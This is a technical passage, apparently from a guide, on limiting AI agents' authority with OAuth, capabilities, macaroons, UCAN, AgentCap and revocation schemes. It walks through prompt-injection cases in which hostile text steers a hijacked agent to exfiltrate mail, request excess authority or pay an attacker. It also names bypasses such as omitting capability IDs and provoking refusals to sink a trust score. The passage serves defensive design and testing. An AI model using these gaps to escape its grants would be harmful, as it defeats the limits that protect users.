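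### The specification's confused-deputy warning

Model Context Protocol describes an attack on MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. The attack works if the proxy uses one client ID with that company for all its own clients.

1. The user approves the proxy at a mail provider, which stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives attacker.com as its return address, and sends the user a link.
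3. The user clicks the link. The mail provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy receives a code from the provider, creates a code of its own for the new client, and sends it to attacker.com.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the mailbox through the proxy.

The user approved the proxy but not the attacker's client. To prevent the attack, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the mail provider. The page has to name the client, the scopes and the return address.

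*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July revision as a response to failures of this kind and to confusion about token audiences. Both problems concern how a program obtains or presents a token. If a supplier's text leads a properly authorised agent to send the summary to an outside address, every OAuth check still passes.

### Six differences

The table compares an ordinary token for `mail:send` with the capability in the contracts agent's minimal grant.

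| | Token with `mail:send` | Capability for one message to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name a particular object? | No, only a server and a kind of action | Yes |
| Does it travel with the request? | Yes, but the recipient is a separate argument | Yes, and it includes the recipient |
| Can the holder narrow it? | Only through the authorisation server | Yes |
| Can the holder pass it on? | Yes, but only whole | Yes, whole or narrowed |
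| Can someone revoke it singly? | Sometimes | Yes, if the grantor set this up |
| Does possession suffice? | Usually | Yes |

In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig observe that a scope usually states what access a client wants, but not where the client will use that access. If a token covers several scopes and several servers, it grants every scope at every server. A token for reading and writing at both a contracts server and an archive would allow all four combinations, even if the agent only needed to read contracts and write to the archive.

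A service could define a scope such as `mail:send:dana`, and MCP lets servers choose the required scopes according to a call's arguments. But defining a separate scope for each recipient, file or amount soon becomes unmanageable. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) advises against putting such limits into scopes for this reason. Auth0, which sells authorisation services, gives the example of a support agent that should only make small goodwill refunds but holds `billing:write`, the only billing scope available. The agent's token would let it refund a $10,000 order if a user asked.

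An OAuth token accompanies each request, but the client attaches it automatically while the model writes the recipient's address. This separates designation from authority, as in Hardy's compiler, whereas a capability combines them. The token is ambient to the model because the model never has to select it.

A client can ask the authorisation server for a token with fewer scopes, but it can't create a limit that the server doesn't support. Getting a narrower token also leaves the original permission in place. Campbell and colleagues' standard lets a client get an access token for only one of the services the user approved, but the client's refresh token remains good for all of them. The holder of an object capability can wrap it in a more limited object without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can add restrictions to, offer something similar across a network.

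Copying an OAuth token gives the recipient everything the token allows. If a contracts agent gives its token to a helper so that the helper can write to Dana, the helper can also write to anyone else. With object capabilities, the agent could give the helper a reference that allows only the message to Dana.

An authorisation server may be able to cancel a single OAuth token, but a mail server that checks signed tokens without contacting the authorisation server may accept the token until it expires. Revoking a broad token also interrupts every task that depends on it. Using a separate capability for each task avoids this interruption, but only if the grantor issued references it can revoke.

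Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. An object reference also works for whoever holds it, but the holder can't copy it into an email or a log unless somebody has turned it into text, so it is much harder to steal than a bearer token.

### How far OAuth can move toward capabilities

MCP's audience binding relies on the resource indicators standard, which lets a client specify where a token will work. MCP requires clients to use these indicators, although Fett, Campbell and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. The resource indicators standard recommends naming a whole application or API, so an indicator would normally identify a mail service, for example, rather than a recipient.

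A developer could still use it to build something close to a capability. MCP allows several servers at different paths on one host, so one server could exist only for the contracts task and send a single message to Dana. A token for that server would be useless for anything else. But the developer would have to create and remove such a server for every task, and the limit would come from the server's code rather than from OAuth.

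**Rich authorisation requests** replace short scope names with structured descriptions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of paying €123.50 to one merchant's account. The minimal grant might look like this, with invented field names because each service defines its own:

```
[
  { "type": "file-access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "files": ["acme.pdf", "birch.pdf", "cole.pdf"] },
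  { "type": "file-creation",
    "folder": "/summaries",
    "maximum": 1 },
  { "type": "message",
    "recipient": "dana@example.com",
    "maximum": 1 }
]
```

The token's lifetime would set the 15-minute limit. This approach comes closest to the capability, provided that the services enforce every field and count the uses. Narrowing the permissions automatically is still difficult because the standard has no general way to determine whether one description allows less than another, so an authorisation server needs separate rules for each type.

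Clients also have no standard way to find out how to write these descriptions. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that authorisation servers publish the required form. A service could also respond to an insufficient request with a complete description of the permission it needs. But if hostile text makes an agent try to pay an attacker, the service may return a correctly formed description that includes the attacker's account. The user would then see a precise consent screen, but would still have to notice that the account was wrong.

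MCP's July revision does not build on the standard for rich authorisation requests. Auth0 supports these requests outside MCP. It sends the user's phone an approval request that can include a refund's amount, customer and order number.

**Proof of possession** makes a stolen token useless without the client's private key. In DPoP, designed by Fett and colleagues, the authorisation server ties the token to the client's key. For each request, the client signs a new proof that covers the web address, the method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving server checks that the token and proof belong to the same key.

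The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where a mail service would typically expect the recipient. More importantly, the client will sign any request the model gets it to make. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP can't stop malicious code inside a client from using the token. Nor can it stop a hijacked model from using the token through the client. MCP's list of standards also omits DPoP, though in February a contributor offered an optional version for MCP's Python development kit in *feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support* (nypdmax, 2026).

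Per-file access through a picker is already common. Google Drive's `drive.file` scope covers files that an app created and files that the user opened with it or selected in Google's picker. The user could select the three contracts, as with a powerbox, and the agent would have no access to the other 11,997 files. But the scope also lets the app change the selected files, and access is granted to the app rather than to a single task, so an agent that handles 20 tasks with three different files each could end up with access to 60 files. A file picker also doesn't limit who receives the summary.

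An agent application can show such a picker itself, but MCP's authorisation rules don't provide one. Rich authorisation requests let the user make a similar choice on the consent screen. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its identifier, the user selects the record, and the authorisation server adds the identifier to the permission.

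### A proposal for task-specific tokens

Semgrep argues that OAuth can establish whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation should have access to a particular resource. This describes ordinary scopes well, but rich authorisation requests can specify the resource. They still can't be used to determine whether that choice came from the user or from a hostile document.

Semgrep proposes an addition to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Before using a tool, an agent would request a capability with specific limits, such as permission to read one quarter's reports for a few minutes. The server would issue a token that granted no more than the agent requested and the server's policy allowed. Each later call would include the capability's ID, and the server would refuse calls outside the capability's limits.

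Object capabilities would make authority specific to a task, but two weaknesses remain. The agent requests its own capabilities, so a hijacked agent could request as much authority as the policy permits. Also, during the second of three migration stages, servers would accept calls without a capability ID and fall back to ambient authority, so an attacker could avoid the new limits by leaving the ID out.

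### The case for OAuth

Companies need to know who did something as well as whether a program had permission. An OAuth token can identify the user and the client, and logs can connect both to each request, whereas a basic object reference identifies neither. A capability system can add identification by giving each agent its own forwarding object and recording its use, but somebody has to build that, while companies already run OAuth-based login systems and audit logs.

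Central control is another advantage of OAuth. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension lets a company's administrators see and control which MCP servers employees use, without requiring employees to authorise each one. Auth0 describes routing all token requests through one service, which can record each token it issues and immediately stop issuing new ones for a connection. If an employee leaves, an administrator can cut off access without tracking down every reference the employee's agents received.

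OAuth also works between organisations that don't share an operating system or programming language. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment may involve several companies' systems. One company's server can't use an object reference from inside another company's program, but both companies' systems can check a token.

Companies can add finer rules without changing the token. The profile by OpenID (2026) has a gateway or MCP server query a policy service before each tool call, because OAuth alone doesn't provide enough detail. Auth0's example stores a $50 refund limit for one agent and one order, so a $75 refund fails. But the rule checks each refund separately, so 200 refunds of $50 would return $10,000 unless something else counts them.

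A company can keep OAuth's accounts, logs and administrative controls without giving the agent the OAuth token. A gateway can hold the token and give the agent only a handle for the message to Dana. Someone then has to maintain the gateway and trust it, because the token lets it send mail to anyone.

### Whether tokens are already capabilities

One objection to the comparison is that a bearer token already meets much of the definition of a capability. Nobody can feasibly forge it, it grants certain operations, and anyone who holds it can use it. On that view, a `mail:send` token is a capability for one object, the user's outgoing mail, which accepts any recipient.

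An OAuth token can reasonably be called a capability already, so replacing the word "token" with "capability" wouldn't make an agent safer. But a token that lets an agent send messages to anyone grants far more authority than it needs to message one person. The model still chooses the recipient by writing a string, and the holder can't create a narrower token that works only for that recipient. A token from a rich authorisation request that permits one payment to one account is much closer to an object capability.

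For agents, how narrow the authority is matters more than whether possession alone is enough to use it. The contracts agent's user is protected because the authority covers only one message to Dana, whatever form that authority takes. A DPoP token is less like a pure capability than a bearer token is, because possessing it isn't enough to use it, but this makes it safer if it leaks. Handles that work only in one agent's table have the same advantage.

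### How to test the tokens

The tester should use the agent's real token in a test account and send requests directly, without the model. As in the sandbox tests, each forbidden request has a permitted counterpart.

| Permitted request | Request that should fail |
|---|---|
| Send the summary to Dana | Send it to another test address, or to Dana a second time |
| Read a supplier contract | Read or change a fourth contract |
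| Use the token at its own MCP server | Use it at another MCP server |
| Use a DPoP token with its key | Use a copy of the token without the key |

A token with only `mail:send` will fail the first test. If a gateway provides the missing limits, the tester should send the same requests through it and confirm that the agent can't get the underlying token and bypass the gateway.

The tester should record the token's scopes before a task, after each scope challenge, and at the start of the next task. If the second task starts with `files:write` only because the first one needed it, authority is accumulating. To test a proxy, the tester can approve one client, register a second with a different redirect URI, and open the second client's authorisation link in the same browser. The proxy should show a consent page naming the second client before it sends any authorisation code to the new URI.

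## Narrowing authority when it passes to another agent or service

Suppose the contracts agent asks a second agent to read Acme's contract and report the prices. The second agent needs only that file, not the other two contracts or the message to Dana, and it will read any hostile text Acme has planted. The coding agents that Bouras and colleagues tested were much harder to attack when each had only the permissions its own part of the work required.

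The quickest way to set up the helper is to give it a copy of the contracts agent's credential. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, calls this impersonation and compares it to a night-club guest telling a friend the secret code for the door. The club can't tell which of them came in, and the guest can't shut the friend out without changing the code. With real delegation, the helper's permission can be revoked separately, and the logs show that the helper used it.

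Some systems forbid an agent to pass on its authority. Bucci and colleagues argue this makes things worse, because the agent can still share its secret with a helper or make requests on the helper's behalf. The logs then identify the wrong agent.

### How a macaroon adds a limit that the next holder can't remove

A macaroon is a token whose authority its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds the token from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody else can feasibly produce one for a new message or work out the key from the code.

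A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. Adding a caveat replaces the signature with an HMAC of the caveat, using the old signature as the key. If the file service's secret key is K, the contracts task might produce this chain:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only: acme.pdf, birch.pdf, cole.pdf")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "acme.pdf only")
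```

The service first issues token 81, with signature s0, to trusted software that acts for the user. At this point the token covers all 12,000 files.

1. The trusted software adds the first caveat and computes s1. It gives the contracts agent the identifier, the caveat and s1, but not s0.
2. The contracts agent adds the second caveat and computes s2. It gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and s2, but not s1.

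When the helper asks for Acme's contract, the service recomputes the chain from K and the text of the token. If the result matches s2 and the request satisfies both caveats, the service sends the file.

Now suppose text in the contract leads the helper to try to access `birch.pdf`. If the helper deletes the second caveat, it has to match the s1 that the service computes, and it doesn't have s1. It would also need s1 as the key to change the caveat to name `birch.pdf`. The helper can use s2 to add a third caveat, "birch.pdf only", but no file satisfies both that and "acme.pdf only".

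A hijacked contracts agent could still pass on s1 without narrowing it, so the software that launches helpers should add the caveat itself. To enforce a limit of one message to Dana, the mail service also needs to count messages, since a copied macaroon works as well as the original.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a virus scanner has cleared the file. The contracts agent generates a new key and encrypts one copy for the scanner, along with the condition to check. It encrypts another copy for the file service, using the macaroon's current signature, which the file service can recompute, as the encryption key. If the file is clean, the scanner issues a second macaroon signed with the new key, and the helper presents both macaroons. The file service doesn't need a relationship with the scanner.

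The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires the key K, and anyone who has K can rewrite the caveats. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over SPKI/SDSI, an older certificate system, are that they are faster and easier to adopt.

### Biscuit, UCAN and OAuth token exchange

Biscuit keeps the idea of adding restrictions but uses public-key signatures. Any service with the issuer's public key can check a token but can't use that key to issue one. To narrow a token, the holder appends a block of checks written in a logic language, using a temporary key pair that it then destroys. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can narrow it further.

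UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) uses a chain of signed certificates, each naming the party giving authority and the party receiving it. The helper signs its request with its own key, so UCAN can "transfer authority without transferring cryptographic keys", as its delegation specification puts it. The helper's key should stay in trusted software, where hostile text can't persuade the model to reveal it.

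In OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), the contracts agent presents its token to the authorisation server and asks for another one for the helper. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) compares token exchange with UCAN and several other systems. The table adds macaroons and Biscuit.

| | Can the holder narrow it offline? | Who can verify it? | How does the verifier learn of a revocation? |
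|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Yes | Only the issuing service | From its own records or a fresh outside proof |
| Biscuit | Yes, unless sealed | Anyone with the issuer's public key | From records kept outside the token |
| UCAN | Yes | Anyone with the chain and its public keys | From a store of revoked certificates |
| Token exchange | No | Anyone with the server's public key, if the token is signed | By asking the server; otherwise the token works until it expires |

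Offline narrowing helps most when agents start many short-lived helpers or work across companies. Inside one company, where the authorisation server is always reachable, token exchange may be the better choice because the server can record every delegation in one place. Zagidulin and Caballero favour capabilities and criticise OAuth for needing the server at every hop, but they note that a UCAN helper can see the whole chain of parties above it. Using a new identifier for each delegation hides the identities of most of those parties.

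All four formats depend on the receiving service to enforce their limits. A mail service that can't check recipients can't enforce a "Dana only" caveat. A macaroon at least fails safely, because the service must confirm every caveat before it accepts the request.

### AgentCap's tokens and the rule for passing them on

*AGENTCAP* combines a central policy with delegation between agents. Its signed tokens have 13 fields. They identify the agent and the permitted use, and they record the token's ID, the time of issue, the agent's trust score at that time, the capabilities the agent must already hold, the groups of capabilities it may not combine, and a reference to the audit record.

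The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which it does after repeated anomalies.
2. The requested tool matches a capability in the developer's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
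6. The agent holds a valid token for each prerequisite, such as reading the balance before making a payment.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The trust score could block legitimate work. It starts at 0.8, and each anomaly, including any refused request, multiplies it by 0.7. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. In the sample banking policy, a payment requires a score of 0.8. One refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and by these figures the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay anyone. Two more refusals would sandbox the agent. An attacker who can't redirect a payment might therefore still plant text that provokes one forbidden call and so stop the agent from paying bills.

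An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between those types of agent. The new token must cover the same action and resource, and its call budget and lifetime can't exceed the original's. Its remaining depth, the maximum number of further times agents can pass it on, must be smaller than the original's. The gateway checks every signature in the chain back to the policy engine. This takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain.

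This rule is less flexible than a macaroon's caveats. If the contracts agent's token covers the contracts folder, the agent can't narrow it to Acme's contract for the helper, because the resource has to stay the same. The rule is also applied to each new token and its parent separately from any limit on their total. An agent allowed to send one message could keep its token and delegate another with a budget of one, which would allow two messages unless the gateway counts both against a shared budget.

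### What AgentCap's tests found

*AGENTCAP* reports results for two models on AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
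| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o (three of the 97 tasks) and 7.2 points for GPT-5.4 (seven tasks). On InjecAgent, the drops were 3.9 and 2.0 points, respectively. Each condition had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

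The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some only tried to make the agent write something in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Some used an argument the policy didn't protect, and some used a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The developers froze each policy before the tests, so the same gaps were probably there for GPT-5.4, but it didn't act on the attacks that could have used them. An attacker who knew the policy could target those gaps, but AgentCap's developers left tests against such adaptive attackers to future work. The two zeros are therefore weak evidence of how AgentCap would hold up against someone trying to get around it.

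On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap had about the same attack success rate as Progent, in which a model writes the policy for each request. AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without attacks, compared with 68.04% for Progent, and 74.88% under attack, compared with 59.64%. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model expected, which blocked legitimate calls. But AgentCap's developers wrote its policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas Progent had to work out a policy during each run, so the comparison partly measures the value of knowing the tasks beforehand.

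None of these benchmarks tests delegation. In separate tests, AgentCap refused all nine of its developers' attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Their policy checker, which looks for contradictions before deployment, also found a real mistake in a customer-service policy. No agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a capability that another forbade.

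### How far AgentCap is an object-capability system

AgentCap's tokens are unforgeable, and an agent can pass one on explicitly, as the object-capability model requires. But holding a token isn't enough to use it, because the gateway also checks which agent presents it and in which session. The policy engine, not the holder, decides which types of agent may receive one. As with DPoP tokens, this departure from the model is harmless in itself and makes leaks less dangerous.

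A more important difference is that the agent can request a new token before every call. In an object-capability system, the contracts agent's authority is the list of references it holds. With AgentCap, its authority is everything the policy engine would grant on request, and a hijacked model can make those requests. A token also doesn't always designate a particular object. The sample payment token covers "bank_account/transfers", while the model supplies the recipient as an argument and a separate check examines where that name came from. AgentCap is therefore closer to a strict authorisation service that issues single-use tokens than to an object-capability system. It could approach the contracts task's minimal grant if trusted software wrote a new policy for each task, with resources as narrow as one file or one recipient.

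### The capability proposal for A2A

Semgrep published its proposal for task-specific capabilities in A2A as a blog post in January 2026. In that version, the agent still writes a file path in each call. The GitHub version, kurt-r2c's *SEP*, usefully replaces the path with opaque handles. The agent describes what it needs, such as the reports for one quarter, and receives handles for the matching documents. It then uses a handle together with the capability's ID.

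When one agent gives another a task, it attaches capabilities and states how to narrow them. The contracts agent could attach its reading capability but limit it to Acme's handle, one operation and five minutes. The proposal leaves the token format open, so an implementation could use macaroons or Biscuit. However, the narrowing request it defines goes to the agent that issued the capability, so it requires a connection to that agent.

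The migration has three phases. In the first, services advertise the capabilities they offer, and callers may keep using ambient authority if they explicitly declare it. In the second, an attacker can leave out the capability ID. In the third, services reject any call without a valid capability.

Even the last phase makes an exception for old services, which may offer a "legacy" capability that allows every operation. An agent with that capability would comply with the protocol but have as much authority as before.

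By February 2026, the GitHub draft had one reply, from Tenuo, whose software already issues signed capabilities that agents can narrow. Tenuo had also written its own specification. A2A has since reached version 1.0 without any visible move toward the proposal. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide from September, covers signed descriptions of agents and a way to request authorisation during a task, but no capability grants.

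Under that procedure, a helper that needs a credential or an approval pauses its task and explains why. If the agent that delegated the task can't decide, it also pauses and passes the request up. A request that reaches a person becomes another approval prompt. Credentials should be sent outside this chain, because every agent in it could read them. The procedure helps agents ask for more authority, but it doesn't let an agent delegate only part of the authority it has.

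### OCapN and references between machines

OCapN (Object Capability Network) extends object references across a network. Two machines set up a session, and each refers to the other's objects by their numbered positions in a table that belongs to that session. The numbers are useless outside that session, like the contracts agent's "c2".

If the contracts agent holds a reference to an object on a file server, it could relay the helper's requests. Tallon, in *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network*, describes third-party handoffs, which make this relay unnecessary. capOS's *Research*, a set of notes for an operating-system project, sets out the steps:

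1. The contracts agent tells the file server to set the reference aside for the helper.
2. It sends the helper a signed certificate that names the helper as the recipient.
3. The helper presents the certificate to the server with its own signature.
4. The server checks both signatures and that nobody has used the certificate before, then gives the helper its own reference.

Someone who copies the certificate can't redeem it without the helper's key. To narrow the authority, the file server could offer a new object that only reads Acme's contract, and the contracts agent would pass the helper a reference to that object. A programmer writes the limit in ordinary code, so it can cover things that a token's caveats may not, such as the number of messages. If the contracts agent hosts the new object itself, though, the helper's requests go through the agent.

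OCapN is not ready to serve as a common standard. Its developers have written three draft specifications and a test suite and plan to go to a standards body, but they describe it in their repository as "still pre-specification". Changes to the draft made a 2026 release of Goblins, the best-known implementation, incompatible with programs built on earlier versions (Thompson and Lemmer-Webber, *Spritely Goblins v0.18.0*). In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, serefayar recommends OCapN for isolating agents from one another but acknowledges limited adoption, immature tools and the need to commit a whole architecture to it. A company whose agents use MCP and A2A would have to build a gateway to translate between those protocols and OCapN.

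Biscuit and UCAN are easier to add to an existing service. The Eclipse Foundation has hosted Biscuit since 2025 and reviewed its progress in July 2026. UCAN's main specification, *User Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) Specification* (Gozalishvili, Holmgren and colleagues), is a release candidate for version 1.0.

### How to test a delegation

The tester should replace the helper's model with a script that has exactly what the helper received. The script should first read Acme's contract, which should work. It should then request `birch.pdf`, resend its token without the last restriction, and resend it with `birch.pdf` in place of `acme.pdf`. All three should fail. If tokens are tied to an agent or session, a second script should also try the helper's token from a different one.

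The tester can check shared limits by giving both the contracts agent and the helper the right to send the one message to Dana, then having both try at the same time. Dana should receive only one message. The log should show which agent sent it and who gave that agent the right.

Finally, the tester should search the helper's prompt, files and environment variables for the contracts agent's own credential. A helper that inherits its parent's environment variables may hold that broad credential as well as the narrow one.

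## Expiry and revocation of an agent's grants

Once the helper has reported Acme's prices, it no longer needs Acme's contract, but its reference to the contract still works. An ordinary object reference lasts as long as its holder keeps it. To grant access for a limited time, the grantor has to hand out a reference it can switch off or a token with built-in limits.

### A forwarder with a switch

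Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, studied the conflict between letting programs pass capabilities on freely and taking those capabilities back later. Redell's solution, which programmers call a caretaker, is to hand out a forwarding object and keep the switch that disables it. A simplified version in JavaScript looks like this:

```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
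  let enabled = true;
  const ref = {
    call(method, ...args) {
      if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
      return target[method](...args);
    }
  };
  return { ref, revoke() { enabled = false; } };
}
```

The software that launches the contracts agent keeps `revoke` and gives the agent only `ref`. After the launcher calls `revoke`, every call through `ref` fails, including calls by a helper that got `ref` from the agent. In the 2006 thesis *Robust Composition*, Miller points out that the agent still holds the forwarder and has only lost what the forwarder let it do, a distinction people miss when they claim capabilities can't be revoked. If an agent uses handles such as c1, the gateway's table already works as a forwarder, and trusted software can revoke a handle by deleting its entry.

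A caretaker protects only the object it wraps. Suppose the launcher wraps a folder object that contains the three contracts:

```
const { ref, revoke } = makeCaretaker(folder);
const acme = ref.call("open", "acme.pdf");
revoke();
acme.read();                     // still works
ref.call("open", "birch.pdf");   // fails: revoked
```

The folder's `open` method returned the contract object itself, and the caretaker passed it on unchanged. *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2012) describes a simpler leak. If the target has a method that returns `this`, the object the method belongs to, the caller gets a direct reference to the object the caretaker was supposed to guard.

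### How a membrane closes the gap

A membrane starts with one forwarder. It wraps every object that passes through it, in either direction, in another forwarder controlled by the same switch.

The agent holds F′, a wrapper for the folder F. When it opens Acme's contract, A, it receives a wrapper, A′. Suppose the folder also has a method, `latest`, which takes a contract and a progress-reporting function and returns the newest version of the contract. The agent calls `F′.latest(A′, p)`, where p is its own function.

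1. F′ checks the switch. If someone has revoked the grant, the call fails here.
2. A′ is one of the membrane's own wrappers and is going back to the side it came from, so the membrane replaces it with A. The folder receives the original contract and can find it among its files.
3. The function p belongs to the agent, so the membrane gives the folder a wrapper, p′. If the folder passes an object to p′, the membrane wraps that object before the agent gets it.
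4. The folder finds that Acme's contract is already the newest version and returns A.
5. The membrane already has a wrapper for A, so it returns A′ again. The agent can compare the result with the A′ it sent and see that they are the same object.

Revoking the grant disables F′, A′ and p′ together. The replacement in step 2 skips the membrane's checks, but Yang (2013) explains in a blog post on membranes that this is safe because only objects on the original's own side can access the unwrapped object.

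The shortest versions of the code omit steps 2 and 5. Without them, A′ would come back to the folder as a wrapper around a wrapper, and opening the same contract twice would give the agent two objects that compare as different. Van Cutsem and Miller fix this with two tables, one for finding an object's wrapper and one for finding the object inside a wrapper. The tables don't keep objects in memory after the rest of the program has stopped using them.

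A membrane is harder to write than a caretaker because it has to intercept every operation that code can perform on an object. Van Cutsem and Miller's design intercepts 15, including listing an object's properties and deleting one. The membrane also has to wrap errors, since they can carry references. Each crossing runs extra code. Van Cutsem and Miller expected this overhead to be acceptable if wrappers sit only between large parts of a program, but they published no measurements for membranes. Firefox uses membranes to separate scripts from different sites, so the overhead is evidently acceptable in a large product. One switch controls everything that has crossed a membrane, so a launcher needs a separate membrane for each grant it may want to revoke independently.

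Strings and numbers, including strings that carry authority, pass through unwrapped because Miller treats data as "irrevocable knowledge". If `open` returned a secret download link instead of an object, the link would still work after revocation.

### The exposure bound and other ways to stop a grant

A forwarder works only if every call goes through it. When a mail service checks a signed token without contacting anyone, nobody can switch the token off, so its limits have to be set in advance. Suppose that at the moment someone decides to revoke the token, it has B uses and T seconds left, and the service accepts at most r calls a second. Then:

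```
calls after the decision ≤ min(B, r × T)
```

An agent that makes two calls a second can make up to 60 more calls with a token that expires in 30 seconds. If the token is limited to one call, the agent can make only one, however much time is left. A new 15-minute token with no call limit would allow 1,800 calls at the same rate.

The bound holds only if the service enforces the rate, since a hijacked agent will send requests as fast as it can. The service also has to count every copy of the token against the same budget. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that it has to check the shared budget and reserve a use in one step, so that two agents can't both take the last use. The bound limits the number of calls rather than the damage they do, and a single payment can be large.

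In an online check, the service queries the issuer before each call to confirm that the token is still valid. Services often cache the result to save time. If a service caches it for ten seconds, a revoked token can still work for another 20 calls at two calls a second. When the issuer is unreachable, the service has to either refuse legitimate calls or accept tokens that may have been revoked.

The seL4 kernel can revoke capabilities directly because it records which ones were derived from which others. Its revoke operation deletes every capability derived from a given one, in any process, but keeps the original. A launcher that holds the original capability can therefore cut off the agent and all its helpers at once. For most kinds of object, however, seL4 records only one level of copies below the original. If the agent copies its capability for a helper, the two copies count as siblings,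 so the agent can't use revoke to cut off only the helper. Gligor proposed a related method in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*. The system keeps a graph of all copies of a capability, and the programs that made the copies can't access the graph.

| | Who can stop it early? | New calls possible after the decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder or membrane | Whoever holds the switch | None once the switch is off | Every call has to go through it |
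| Expiry time | Nobody | Rate × remaining lifetime | May end in the middle of a task |
| Use budget | Nobody | Remaining budget | All copies must share one count |
| Online check | The issuer | Rate × time the service remembers an answer | Depends on reaching the issuer |
| seL4's revoke | A holder of the original capability | None once the operation finishes | Works only within one seL4 system |

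These methods work well together. A gateway can remove the agent's handle immediately, while the token the gateway holds has a short lifetime in case it leaks. Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages, should also have a budget.

### Ending a grant with its task

An expiry time is a guess at how long the work will take. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, a token may outlast its task or expire partway through. If the contracts agent's grant lasts 15 minutes and the work takes 16, the agent could save the summary but be unable to send it. Asking the user to renew the grant each time would bring back approval fatigue.

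*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends automatic renewal. Every capability has a finite lifetime, which delegation can't extend, and a controller reissues it at intervals for as long as the work continues. With 30-second tokens, a one-hour task would need about 120 renewals and no extra consent prompts. If the controller crashed or stopped renewing, the agent's authority would end within 30 seconds. The controller shouldn't renew a grant merely because the agent requests it, since a hijacked agent would keep sending requests.

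A grant can also end when a particular event occurs. TACIT does this inside a program by invalidating a file capability at the end of its block. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to a coding agent's subtasks with a system called PORTICO. In the main example, the agent is adding a timeout setting to one source file and finds that it must also change a second file.

1. The agent requests access to the second file. A contract written before the task allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for the file.
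2. The agent edits the file and runs the tests.
3. When the tests pass, PORTICO revokes the handles and removes them from the list of actions that the model sees.
4. If the model writes an old handle in a later call, PORTICO refuses the call before it has any effect.

In PORTICO, only trusted software or an authenticated person can report the event that ends a grant. PORTICO ignores any statement by the model that the subtask is complete, so the model cannot end or extend a grant this way.

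Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. The two did equally well on the tasks. After the subtasks ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a grant, while the other version allowed all ten. The sample is small, but the result follows from the rule, so the test mainly confirms that PORTICO applies it correctly. Writing the contract is harder, because PORTICO will enforce any mistake in it.

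Hiding unavailable actions also seems to reduce the number of blocked attempts. In four further test tasks, the model made 84 blocked attempts when shown a broad list of actions, many of which it had no right to carry out, and 67 when shown a narrower list. No forbidden action took effect with either list.

### Jobs, helpers and calls already under way

Suppose the contracts agent's grant expires at 5 p.m., but before then the agent asks the mail service to send the summary at 6. The message is already in the mail service's queue, so deleting the agent's handle doesn't stop it. If the user wants the message to go out anyway, the grant should have explicitly allowed scheduling it. Otherwise, the service has to record which grant each job depends on and check that grant again before running the job.

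*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how easily someone can wrongly believe that a long-running agent has stopped. In the paper's example, an agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still take the job from the queue and use the reservation.

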